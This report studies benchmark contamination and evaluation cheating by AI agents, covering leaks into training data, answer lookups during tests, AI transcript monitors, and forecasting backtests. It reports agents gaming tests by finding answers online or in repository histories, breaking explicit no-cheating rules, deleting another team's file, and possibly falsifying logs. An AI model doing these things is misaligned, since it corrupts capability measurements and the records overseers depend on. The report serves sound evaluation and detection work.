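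Even with a clean reference model, an evaluator could not tell from the drop alone whether the model had memorised the tasks or been trained narrowly on similar ones, because we would expect a high score on the originals and a lower score on the altered versions in either case. The evaluator could try to distinguish the two by testing the model on unpublished tasks that the same authors wrote in the same style. A narrowly trained model should do about as well on these as on the originals, while a model that memorised the originals should do worse.

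Practising on similar tasks reveals no hidden answers, so it isn't a leak under the definition used here. But whether the agent practised on similar tasks or had access to leaked answers, the original score is too high an estimate of how well it will handle an unusual request.

### Marking leaked questions wrong

An evaluator who knows which questions leaked can mark them wrong and recalculate the score. Qin and colleagues did this for the four base models described earlier, counting a question as leaked if the model had written it out in full with its answer. The table shows each model's average over 20 benchmarks.

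| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 |

If every leaked question is counted as wrong, ERNIE falls from first place to last. This correction is too severe, because it assumes that the model would have failed all of those questions without the leak. It lowers ERNIE's score on GSM8K, a school arithmetic test, from 91.21% to 17.21%, which is implausibly low for a model this strong.

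The same figures give ERNIE's accuracy on questions it had not written out. On GSM8K, these were 19.9% of the questions, and correct answers to them made up 17.21% of the test, so ERNIE got about 86% of them right (17.21 / 19.9). By the same calculation, it got about 92% of the leaked questions right. On OpenBookQA, it got about 97% of the other questions right and 99% of the leaked ones.

These small gaps suggest, but don't prove, that ERNIE could have answered most of the leaked questions anyway. ERNIE may also have trained on questions it never wrote out, which would raise its score on both groups, and the groups may differ in difficulty. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that found much larger gaps, of 32% to 62.5%, between models' performance on the coding questions most and least similar to their training data. Some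 of that difference could arise because common exercises are easier and more widely copied.

Rescoring is more useful for setting limits on a model's score without the leak than for estimating it. If the detected questions were the only leak, and seeing them never lowered a score, ERNIE's average without the leak would be between 68.55 and 85.17. That range includes the scores of all three other models, so ERNIE could be the best of the four or the worst. DeepSeek's range is only 1.5 points wide, so the detected leak can't explain much of its score.

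### Training models with and without the answers

Researchers can measure the effect directly if they control what a model sees in training. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) did this with 2,048 programming tasks that no model could solve by reasoning alone. Each task has an identifying code and offers four values to complete a database query or a short Python program. For the experiment, Singh created a private list of the correct value for each code. Singh ran all four versions of every program to check that only the listed value passed all the hidden tests.

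Singh then split the tasks in half and trained two adapters (small add-ons that change a model's behaviour), one on the answers to each half. Each answer appeared in two formats, with 32 copies of each. Both adapters then attempted every task 16 times. Since one adapter had seen the answer to each task and the other hadn't, differences in difficulty between tasks could not affect the comparison.

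| Model and type of task | Answer not seen | Answer seen | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 |

Without the answer, the models did no better than guessing among four options, and with it they improved slightly in all four cases. If a model either remembers an answer or guesses, the largest gain corresponds to remembering about 14% of the answers and the smallest to about 4%.

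The results don't show whether larger models benefit more. Gemma has more than four times as many parameters as Mistral, but it gained more only on the database tasks. Singh also used different settings for the two models, including how strongly the adapter affected the output. Singh taught the models the answers intensively after their main training, so the gains don't predict the effect of a test that appears somewhere in a web-scale training set.

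Schaeffer and colleagues studied leaks during the main training, using the small models described earlier. They varied the number of copies of the MATH test in the training data from 0 to 3,162 and the model's size from 34 million to 344 million parameters. A single copy was enough to make a model assign unusually high probability to the test's wording. But models trained on up to ten copies scored close to clean models, which clearly shows that a model can see a test without scoring higher on it. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies.

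The MATH test contains about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies is a lot for such small models. The copies made up about a fifth of the smallest model's training text and 2% of the largest model's. Larger models benefited more from the same number of copies. Today's leading models are far larger than any in this experiment and might benefit from fewer copies, so ten isn't a safe limit for them.

The two experiments gave different results on reworded questions. Singh's models kept almost all their gains when the tasks were paraphrased, and still gained between 2.80 and 5.60 points when the names of tables or data fields changed. Schaeffer and colleagues' models failed reworded problems, and did no better when only the numbers changed. The results probably differ because Singh's reworded tasks kept the same identifying code and the same correct value. The model only had to connect the two, whereas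 a model taking the MATH test has to write out a whole solution. Paraphrasing a test can therefore leave a leak in place if the answer stays the same.

### When seeing the test makes little difference

Schaeffer and colleagues found that several conditions weaken the effect of a leak, including further training on other text. They trained some models on up to 16 times as much data without adding more copies of the test. When the training data contained many copies, the extra training made the test's solutions less probable, which suggests that it diluted what the models had memorised. When the data contained few or no copies, the extra training made the solutions more probable, because the models improved in general.

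Training on MATH's separate set of practice problems had a similar effect. It made the test solutions more probable for models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test, but less probable for those that had seen more than ten. The heavily contaminated models learned something general from the practice problems, but lost more by forgetting the memorised solutions.

Scores also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token. Raising the temperature from zero to one roughly halved the scores of models with ten copies or fewer, but cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40.

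Errors are more likely to spoil long memorised solutions. If a model has a 99% chance of choosing each memorised token correctly, and one wrong token ruins the solution, it would complete a 100-token solution about 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only about 2% of the time. In the experiment, the largest model was trained on 316 copies of the test. Raising the temperature to one reduced its accuracy by about 45% on problems with solutions of up to 100 tokens, and by nearly 100% on those with solutions of about 400 tokens.

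An evaluator could test a model at several temperatures as a rough check for a leak, but a larger drop in score than other models show would be only weak evidence. Some models are more sensitive to temperature for other reasons, and a capable model can recover from a wrong token by reasoning. Raising the temperature offers less protection against memorized answers on multiple-choice tests, because the model only needs to remember one letter or a few words.

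### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

Seeing a test in advance helps a model most when passing requires information that the model cannot work out by reasoning. This was one of the problems with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 past software bugs that OpenAI released in August 2024. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 because many tests rejected correct solutions and models had seen some of the tasks and their fixes in training. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limits of the models or flaws in the benchmark.

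OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious problems in 59.4% of them, or about 82. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name that the task description didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. Another 5.1% had other faults.

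These 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, not far above the best score at the time. The true limit is probably higher, because OpenAI describes the faulty tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", and a model might guess an unstated name.

OpenAI first suspected a leak when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description didn't specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django, the software in question, might have added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, and predicted that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

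To look for leaks in other models, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks, and Gemini did this for one task when given only the task's ID. Because GPT-5 had the correct fix and could have revealed it, OpenAI used another model to check the strongest examples for hints, then reviewed the published ones by hand.

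OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen, but didn't estimate how many points this added. The 31 suspicious tasks are worth 6.2 points. The leak's effect on GPT-5.2's score could be smaller than that if the model guessed some of the unstated requirements, or larger if memory also helped on ordinary tasks. Testing whether models can recall fixes can't show how large the effect is, because a model that remembers a fix might also have been able to write it.

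OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The same questioning had found fewer and milder leaks there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word. But OpenAI later reported that the pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. As Ganhotra recounts, the company audited those tasks in July 2026, found that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. A model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. It may have remembered or guessed details the tasks left out, or some tests may have accepted faulty work.

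Developers still report scores on these benchmarks, but with warnings. Anthropic says in its release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 that its checks for memorisation flagged some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Ganhotra argues that every published score should come with the results of such checks and, where possible, a second score on a cleaner part of the benchmark. The second score would need the same correction as a score on a new test, because the remaining tasks may be easier or harder than those removed.

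## Did the agent find the answer while taking the test?

An agent that never trained on a test can still come across the answers while taking it. This kind of leak is often easier to find than one in training. The transcript usually shows which pages and files the agent opened, and an evaluator can block a suspected source and run the same questions again. Removing a memorised answer from a finished model is harder.

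### Where agents find answers

The web is the most obvious source, because many benchmarks are public. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) describes how Sonar Deep Research, a search agent from Perplexity, answered a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts. The agent worked out an answer, then found the question and its official answer on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, and gave the official answer instead of its own. Benchmark creators can restrict access to their files on Hugging Face, but anyone who has access can upload an open copy.

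An agent can also find the answer in later versions of a program, which contain the fixes for earlier bugs. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI caught OpenAI's o3 reading newer versions of the library it was supposed to repair, as the second agent did in the opening example. A repository's history, which records every change to the code, can reveal the same fixes if the evaluator forgets to cut it off at the date of the bug. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by the DeepSWE team that Claude Opus exploited this history in 18% to 25% of its passes on SWE-Bench Pro.

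An agent can also learn about the fix from a repository's history without finding the fix itself. CAISI saw Claude Opus 4 open later changes to a repository, including one that altered the tests for the behaviour the model was working on. None of the changes it opened was the official fix, but a change to the tests can show what the fix has to do.

Evaluators sometimes leave answers in the test environment, as when CAISI left the solution string in a configuration file. They can also leave reference solutions and grading scripts where an agent can access them.

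Finally, the harness's developer can give the model hints. *Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks* (Stein, Brown et al., 2026) reported that some entries on Terminal-Bench 2 used a harness that loaded instruction files containing answers. The model may then do nothing unusual, because the answer comes with its instructions. Reviewers therefore need to see the full prompt and every file the harness loads, as well as the agent's actions.

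### Blocking the source

Han and colleagues measured how often three Perplexity agents retrieved a Hugging Face copy of the benchmark they were taking. The benchmarks included SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, and GPQA, which asks advanced science questions.

| Benchmark | Sonar Pro | Sonar Reasoning Pro | Sonar Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.36% | 3.44% | 3.36% |
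| SimpleQA | 1.20% | 1.11% | 0.99% |
| GPQA | 2.34% | 1.90% | 4.15% |

The paper's headline figure of about 3% is most accurate for Humanity's Last Exam. On that benchmark, Sonar Deep Research was about 20 percentage points more accurate on the leaked questions than on the rest, and Sonar Pro more than 10 points. This doesn't prove the leak helped, because the leaked questions might have been easier.

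To check, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran the leaked questions, the 3.4% of Humanity's Last Exam for which the agents had found a copy of the benchmark. Accuracy on these questions fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the score on the whole exam would fall by only about half a point. CAISI's *Background*, an introduction to cheating on agent tests, repeats the 15% without mentioning that it applies only to this subset, which makes the effect look about 30 times larger than it was.

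Half a point can still matter when the leading models' scores are close. Han and colleagues note that o3 led o4-mini by only 2.2 points on this benchmark.

The GPQA results show why blocking the source of a leak is more reliable than comparing accuracy on leaked questions with accuracy on the rest. The agents were no more accurate on the leaked GPQA questions than on the others. But Sonar Deep Research did worse on the leaked questions when the researchers blocked Hugging Face, so the leak had been helping. One explanation is that the agent searched more widely on harder questions and so found more leaks there, which would hide the benefit in a comparison with the other questions.

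Blocking one site underestimates the effect of leaks, because answers also appear in papers, blogs and copies elsewhere. Han and colleagues therefore tried broader restrictions. Without any search, Sonar Deep Research got about a third of its usual score on Humanity's Last Exam and less than half on SimpleQA. That drop is only a loose upper limit on how much leaked web pages could have contributed, because most of what an agent finds on the web is ordinary information.

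They also limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search, which suggests that later pages helped. Some of those pages may have discussed the benchmark, and others may have contained useful new information. The date filter is imperfect because some pages lack dates.

Some of the drop could be due to chance. Sonar Pro had 84 leaked questions on Humanity's Last Exam, so a 15-point drop would be about 13 questions. As in a swap test, an evaluator who repeats this experiment should include reruns in which nothing changes.

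The rates are for Perplexity's products in May and June 2025. Han and colleagues also tried search agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. They suspect that some of those search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

### Building an AI reviewer

Blocking works when the evaluator already suspects a source. Reading transcripts can reveal sources that nobody thought of, but large test programmes produce far too many for people to read. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a reviewer made from three language models. Each one receives:

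- a list of the kinds of cheating known for that benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count;
- the full transcript;
- the original score and the intended solution.

Each model reports any cheating it finds, with a confidence from 1 to 10, a reason and the relevant message numbers. CAISI counts a case as detected if the average confidence is at least 5.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that early versions of the reviewer were deliberately oversensitive. Some flagged every internet search, and others flagged every successful solution that differed from the intended one. Staff read the flagged transcripts, tightened the rules and kept their judgements to check later versions. When the three models disagreed, the cause was often an unclear rule.

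Reviewers need the intended solution because the same action can be legitimate in one task and a leak in another. Cybench, a benchmark of hacking challenges from past competitions, asks agents to find a secret string called a flag. Reading the flag from a file on the target server may be the correct last step of an attack, but reading it from the evaluator's configuration files is a leak. CAISI's reviewers wrongly flagged many legitimate solutions at first, and became significantly more reliable once the team gave them the official write-ups.

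This creates a new risk, because the write-ups contain answers. CAISI suggests that benchmark developers share them only on request, or protect them from automated copying, so that models don't train on them and agents can't find them.

People at CAISI checked every successful case in the published results. This removes false alarms but can't show how many cases the reviewer missed. An evaluator could estimate that by reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts, but if cheating is rare, the sample has to be large. If a sample of 300 contains no cheating, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of all unflagged transcripts contain it.

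Long transcripts are particularly hard to review. Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to review hacking transcripts that averaged about 111 messages. The model missed signs of cheating in some transcripts of more than 100 messages. They added a program that searches for suspicious patterns, such as the name of a hacking competition in a web query. The program flags many innocent actions, so the language model then checks each flagged action in context, and a person settles the remaining disagreements.

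### What CAISI found

On Cybench, CAISI's reviewer found four runs, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, in which the model solved a challenge using a flag or walkthrough from the web. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that these runs make up 0.3% of all Cybench logs, which they call a lower bound.

CAISI ran five models once each on 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks. In two of the 2,490 runs (about 0.1%), o3 solved the task after reading a newer version of the code. The reviewer found no runs in which GPT-5, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4 or DeepSeek's R1-0528 solved a task this way.

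CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access so that agents could install software, while other evaluators had been running it without. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly favor either setup, and CAISI noticed the difference only by reading transcripts that the others had published.

### Rerunning flagged questions

Evaluators can't disconnect the agent from the web when searching is the skill they want to measure. OpenAI's BrowseComp benchmark has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. Anthropic explains how it dealt with leaks on this benchmark in a correction to the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, which describes the model's test results.

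An improved detection system flagged 11 unintended solutions in a run where several copies of the model worked together. Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and reran those questions. The model still answered eight of the 11 correctly, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have reduced it to about 85.94%, a drop more than three times as large.

In the best single-agent run, the new system flagged three solutions that the old one had missed. Anthropic marked these wrong without rerunning them, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. Each correction removed three correct answers, but the single agent might have got some of its three right without the leak.

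A rerun has weaknesses too. The model may fail a question the second time by bad luck, or succeed by finding another copy of the answer that isn't on the blocked list. With only 11 questions, Anthropic could have checked the new transcripts by hand.

### Why estimates for hacking tests differ so much

Three audits of Cybench transcripts gave very different estimates of how common cheating is. The figures for Stein and colleagues come from the summary by Kouremetis and colleagues.

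| Audit | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hamin and Edelman | Challenges solved with answers from the web, as a share of all runs | 0.3% |
| Stein and colleagues | Passes that used public solutions or overwrote tests, as a share of passes | 3.4% (16 of 464) |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | Passes in which the agent looked for the answer online or in the test system, as a share of passes | 37.1% (78 of 210) |

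Different denominators explain only a small part of the gap. The 78 passes are 37.1% of all passes but 15.4% of the 506 runs, and the lower figure is still about 50 times CAISI's rate.

The studies' different definitions of cheating matter more. Kouremetis and colleagues flagged any web search that named the challenge or its competition, whether or not the agent found a solution. They would therefore count a pass as cheated even if the model searched for a walkthrough, found nothing and then solved the challenge by itself. CAISI counted only runs in which the leaked answer led to the success. Attempts to cheat are far more common than successful ones. In one of CAISI's checks, for example, all 14 models tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none ever guessed correctly.

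The agents also had different tools. Kouremetis and colleagues gave theirs ready-made tools for searching the web and reading pages, while CAISI's agents went online by writing commands or code. An agent with a search tool is more likely to search the web, although neither study tested this separately.

The two studies also tested mostly different models. CAISI's sample included older models such as GPT-4o, and only o3 and GPT-5, which CAISI describes as more recent and more capable, looked up solutions successfully. Kouremetis and colleagues tested 22 models, most of them from 2026, and 21 tried to cheat at least once. The exception was DeepSeek's R1-0528, which also had no successful lookups in CAISI's sample, but it passed none of the 23 challenges in the later study's main condition, so its result is weak evidence about stronger models.

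Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluations may have had lower rates because their instructions already discouraged cheating. This can't explain the difference from CAISI's rate, because its Cybench prompt didn't tell models not to look up flags or walkthroughs.

Nobody has measured how much each of these factors contributes. Applying both definitions to the same transcripts would show how much of the gap comes from the definitions alone. Until then, 0.3% is best read as a minimum for one set of mostly older models, and 37.1% as the share of passes that an auditor should investigate.

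### Telling agents not to cheat

Kouremetis and colleagues ran every model on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges under three sets of instructions. In the main condition, the instructions did not mention cheating. The standard instructions told the agent to solve the challenge legitimately and not to look for the flag or solution. The severe instructions listed the prohibited actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure.

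| Instruction | Runs with an attempt to cheat | Passes | Passes without cheating | Passes with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 210 | 132 | 78 |
| Standard | 18.6% | 204 | 174 | 30 |
| Severe | 8.5% | 185 | 174 | 11 |

The standard row leaves out one model, Grok 4.20, which ended most of its runs without doing anything. If we also exclude it from the first row, the other 21 models passed 205 times without an instruction and 204 times with the standard one. Passes with cheating fell from 75 to 30, and honest passes rose by almost as much.

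This suggests that the agents often looked for answers to challenges they could have solved anyway. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 challenges in the main condition and cheated on 11 of them. With the standard instruction, it passed 20 and cheated on none. Counting only the eight honest passes would have badly underestimated its ability.

Kouremetis and colleagues recommend reporting the share of tasks that a model passes without cheating alongside its overall pass rate. In the main condition, these were 26.1% and 41.5%. The researchers attribute the whole 15-point gap to cheating, but this is too severe, as is marking every leaked question wrong, because the model might have passed some of those tasks without cheating.

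The severe instruction gives a better estimate of how much the leaks raised the score. It reduced the total from 210 passes to 185, or about 5 percentage points. If the 11 passes that still involved cheating would have failed without it, the leaks added about 7 points. The true figure could be lower, since a threat of automatic failure may also discourage legitimate research.

Leaks may matter more on other tests. Kouremetis and colleagues cite CTFusion, another hacking benchmark, where an instruction not to cheat reduced the pass rate by 29% in relative terms.

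Even under the severe instruction, eight models had at least one cheated pass. Runs with web cheating fell from 161 to 25, but runs in which the agent searched the test system for answers rose from 15 to 20. Seven models did this only under the severe instruction. In seven runs under that instruction, the agent mentioned the rule and then broke it.

Results for individual models are less certain, because each model attempted each challenge only once per condition. Even when no cheating was involved, 18.9% of outcomes changed between conditions. Kouremetis and colleagues therefore advise against drawing conclusions from a difference of four challenges or fewer. Claude Opus 4.8's drop from attempts on 15 challenges to none is much larger.

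Companies rarely apply such corrections to the hacking scores they publish. Kouremetis and colleagues looked at the documents from the four developers in their study that report on hacking ability, and none described checking those results for cheating. Anthropic excluded cheated attempts from the coding scores of Claude Opus 4.7, but not from its hacking scores.

### Tests of newer models

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an analysis of its own hacking tests. The analysis defines cheating as trying to reach the goal by a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. This includes looking up solutions and attacking systems that aren't part of the test. Like the 33.0% figure above, AISI's counts include both successful and failed attempts.

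AISI used a language model to monitor the transcripts for cheating. To estimate how many cases the monitor missed, AISI checked it against examples of cheating that people had found. All five models tried to cheat in some runs. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates, based on 475 runs per model. Kouremetis and colleagues also studied three of these models.

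| Model | AISI's tests | Cybench, no instruction | Cybench, severe instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 56.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 21.7% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43.5% | 4.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | not tested | not tested |

For all three shared models, AISI's rate falls between the other two. This makes sense because AISI's tasks had rules, but the tasks and definitions also differed. Chance alone could move each AISI rate by about 3 points either way, so the order of models with neighbouring rates means little.

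Neither study found a link between a model's capability and how often it cheats. AISI thinks the details of a model's training matter more than its general ability. It also found that asking a model afterwards whether it had cheated was an unreliable way to find out.

AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and to its knowledge no successful cheating has affected them. At rates of 8% to 14%, its reviewers have many attempts to check, but this doesn't mean that the same share of its published successes is false.

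In early December 2026, several outlets reported that the newest agents from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals. The results come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and measured how often each cheated to complete an ordinary task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

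New models don't always have low rates. The tracker lists two Gemini 4 models dated six days apart in November, Neon with a rate of 8.0% and Hydrogen with a rate of 18.6%.

These figures also describe different behaviour from the Cybench studies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file another team was still using. That shortcut was harmful, but it didn't involve finding hidden answers. A model with a low rate on Gray Swan's test might still look up a published solution, especially if nobody has told it not to, so the results can't replace an audit of a particular benchmark.

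### Closing the routes

The most reliable way to prevent these leaks is to remove the answers or the agent's access to them. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline. In its hacking tests, agents can install software and visit sites on an approved list. CAISI also recommends deleting repository histories and leftover files that reveal solutions.

Restricting internet access can make a test less realistic. CAISI saw agents use it to read documentation and to look up the factors of large numbers for cryptography challenges, as human competitors do. Cutting off all access could make a capable agent look weaker than it would be in practice.

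CAISI's old rules for CVE-Bench had a similar problem. They prohibited agents from looking up any additional information about a vulnerability, although CAISI considered it reasonable to download the affected program and study its code. The new rules allow this but prohibit looking up analyses of the vulnerability or code that exploits it. The clearer rules also led CAISI's AI reviewer to raise fewer false alarms.

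Transcript review depends on an accurate record. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, investigates a July 2026 incident which showed that agents may falsify the records reviewers rely on. Evaluators should therefore keep logs where the agent cannot write to them.

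## Can questions about past events test a model's forecasting?

Forecasting is a clear test of reasoning under uncertainty because nobody knows the answer on the day of the forecast. Any information from after that day is a leak. Scoring forecasts can take months or years, so researchers often run a backtest, in which they ask a model about events that have already happened and tell it to forecast from an earlier date. The outcomes are already in news reports, databases and possibly the model's training data. Economists call the advantage from such later information look-ahead bias.

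### How few leaked outcomes it takes

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. It is the average of (p − y)² over all questions, where p is the probability the forecaster gave the event, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

Suppose an expert and an ordinary forecaster answer the same 20 yes-or-no questions. The expert gives the more likely outcome a 75% probability each time and is right on 15. The ordinary forecaster gives it 70% and is right on 14.

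Expert: (15 × 0.25² + 5 × 0.75²) / 20 = 0.1875

Ordinary forecaster: (14 × 0.3² + 6 × 0.7²) / 20 = 0.21

If the ordinary forecaster learns the outcomes of three questions picked at random, their average score falls to about 0.179, which is better than the expert's. A single leaked outcome is enough to beat the expert if the forecaster would have got that question wrong, because it lowers their score to 0.1855.

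Even a vague memory of the outcome can also improve a model's score substantially. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) suppose that a leak moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from the probability the model would have given without the leak to the true outcome. The Brier score squares the error, so it falls by a fraction w(2 − w) on that question. A leak that moves the forecast halfway therefore gives 75% of the improvement that knowing the answer would give.

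### How later information gets in

Evaluators often assume that a model's training text includes nothing written after its stated training cutoff. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that developers publish these dates as guidance for users, and that some cover only the first stage of training. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the meeting's correct date. This may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing the visit in October. A model's release date is a safer limit, provided the developer doesn't later add news to the model's standing instructions.

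Information from after the forecast date can also reach the model through web search. Many backtests let the model search the web but restrict results to pages dated before the forecast. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this restriction on about 390 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, retrieving roughly 100 pages per question. A language model then rated how much each page revealed about the answer.

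| Share of questions with at least one such page | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Major information from after the forecast date | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| The answer itself | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Some pages had changed since their publication date. For a question asked in 2021 about North Korean missile launches, Google returned a database from 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. In another case, an old article contained no later information, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. Other pages carried wrong dates. An omission can also reveal an answer. A timeline of US–Iran conflict that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war answered the question of whether one would start by 2024.

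To measure how leaks affect forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues gave the model gpt-oss-120b different sets of pages for 93 questions from 2025. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that leaked major information or the answer. Search therefore helped little on these questions unless the pages leaked. The researchers had chosen questions for which Google had returned the answer, so the average effect on a whole benchmark would be smaller. The same model rated the pages for leaks and made the forecasts, so it could misread a page the same way both times.

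Filtering each page with another model helps, but some leaks get through. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), a filter caught 320 of 341 leaking results and also discarded 577 clean ones. Of the 1,377 results that reached the forecaster, 21 (1.5%) still leaked. If leaks were spread at random, a forecaster that read 50 results per question would see at least one leak on about half the questions.

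Search rankings can leak information about later events even when every page is old. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, and pages about the Wuhan Institute of Virology ranked high. The institute became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic, so later events probably raised its ranking. A filter that checks the text of each page can't detect this. Evaluators can avoid it by saving a collection of pages before the outcome and searching it with a simple word-matching program. Using today's Google ranking to choose among the saved pages would reintroduce the leak.

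Figures in databases can change too. Paleka and colleagues give the example of Enron, which restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002. Many databases now hold only the corrected numbers, which no forecaster had at the time.

### Questions that give away their answers

The choice of questions can also reveal outcomes. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and an evaluator includes the question in a 2025 backtest. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have been resolved by 2025 only if the answer was "no". A model that knows the date of the backtest can work this out without knowing anything about her health.

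Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% of those in another, PROPHET, had this flaw. In the 20-question example, being given the answers to a tenth of the questions would improve the ordinary forecaster's expected score by 0.021, nearly the whole gap between that forecaster and the expert. Evaluators can avoid the flaw by using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the backtest.

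Questions written from news reports have another bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One question in such a dataset was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the answer is almost certainly "yes". Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on the dataset's earlier questions and gave it no news. It reached up to 80% accuracy on later four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%. On yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, it got only 55%.

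### Looking for a break at the cutoff

The standard check for memorised outcomes is to plot a model's accuracy against the date of each event and see whether accuracy drops after the training cutoff. But a model can also legitimately do better on earlier events, because its training data includes a lot about the months just before the cutoff, and this information gradually goes out of date.

Zhang and Stadie showed that this check can mislead. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the models should not have memorised the outcomes. Four of the five still did significantly better on earlier questions than on later ones, by up to 0.061 on a scale based on the Brier score. They also proved that backtest scores alone can't distinguish leakage from the decline in accuracy as a model's knowledge goes out of date, however many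 questions the evaluator uses.

A sudden break in performance at the training cutoff is better evidence, because legitimate knowledge should fade gradually while memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff. The evaluator compares performance on questions that resolved just before and just after the cutoff, then subtracts the same difference for a model without a cutoff at that date. To test the method, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on the same news-style documents, with the outcomes removed for one copy. The break around the artificial cutoff was 0.052 for the copy that saw the outcomes and 0.012 for the other.

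The benefit averaged only 0.024 per question, less than the size of the break suggested. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so the contaminated copy also leaned towards "no" on later questions and did worse on them, which widened the break.

Zhang and Stadie then tested four leading models for breaks, using models from other companies for comparison. None had a significant break at its own cutoff, although the test could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11. When they instead compared GPT-5.5 with forecasts that related OpenAI models had made before the outcomes were known, they found a break of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff. This is evidence of a leak, but it rests on only 60 questions from before the cutoff, and the comparison with other companies' models gave a smaller, non-significant break of 0.034.

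### Hiding the company's name

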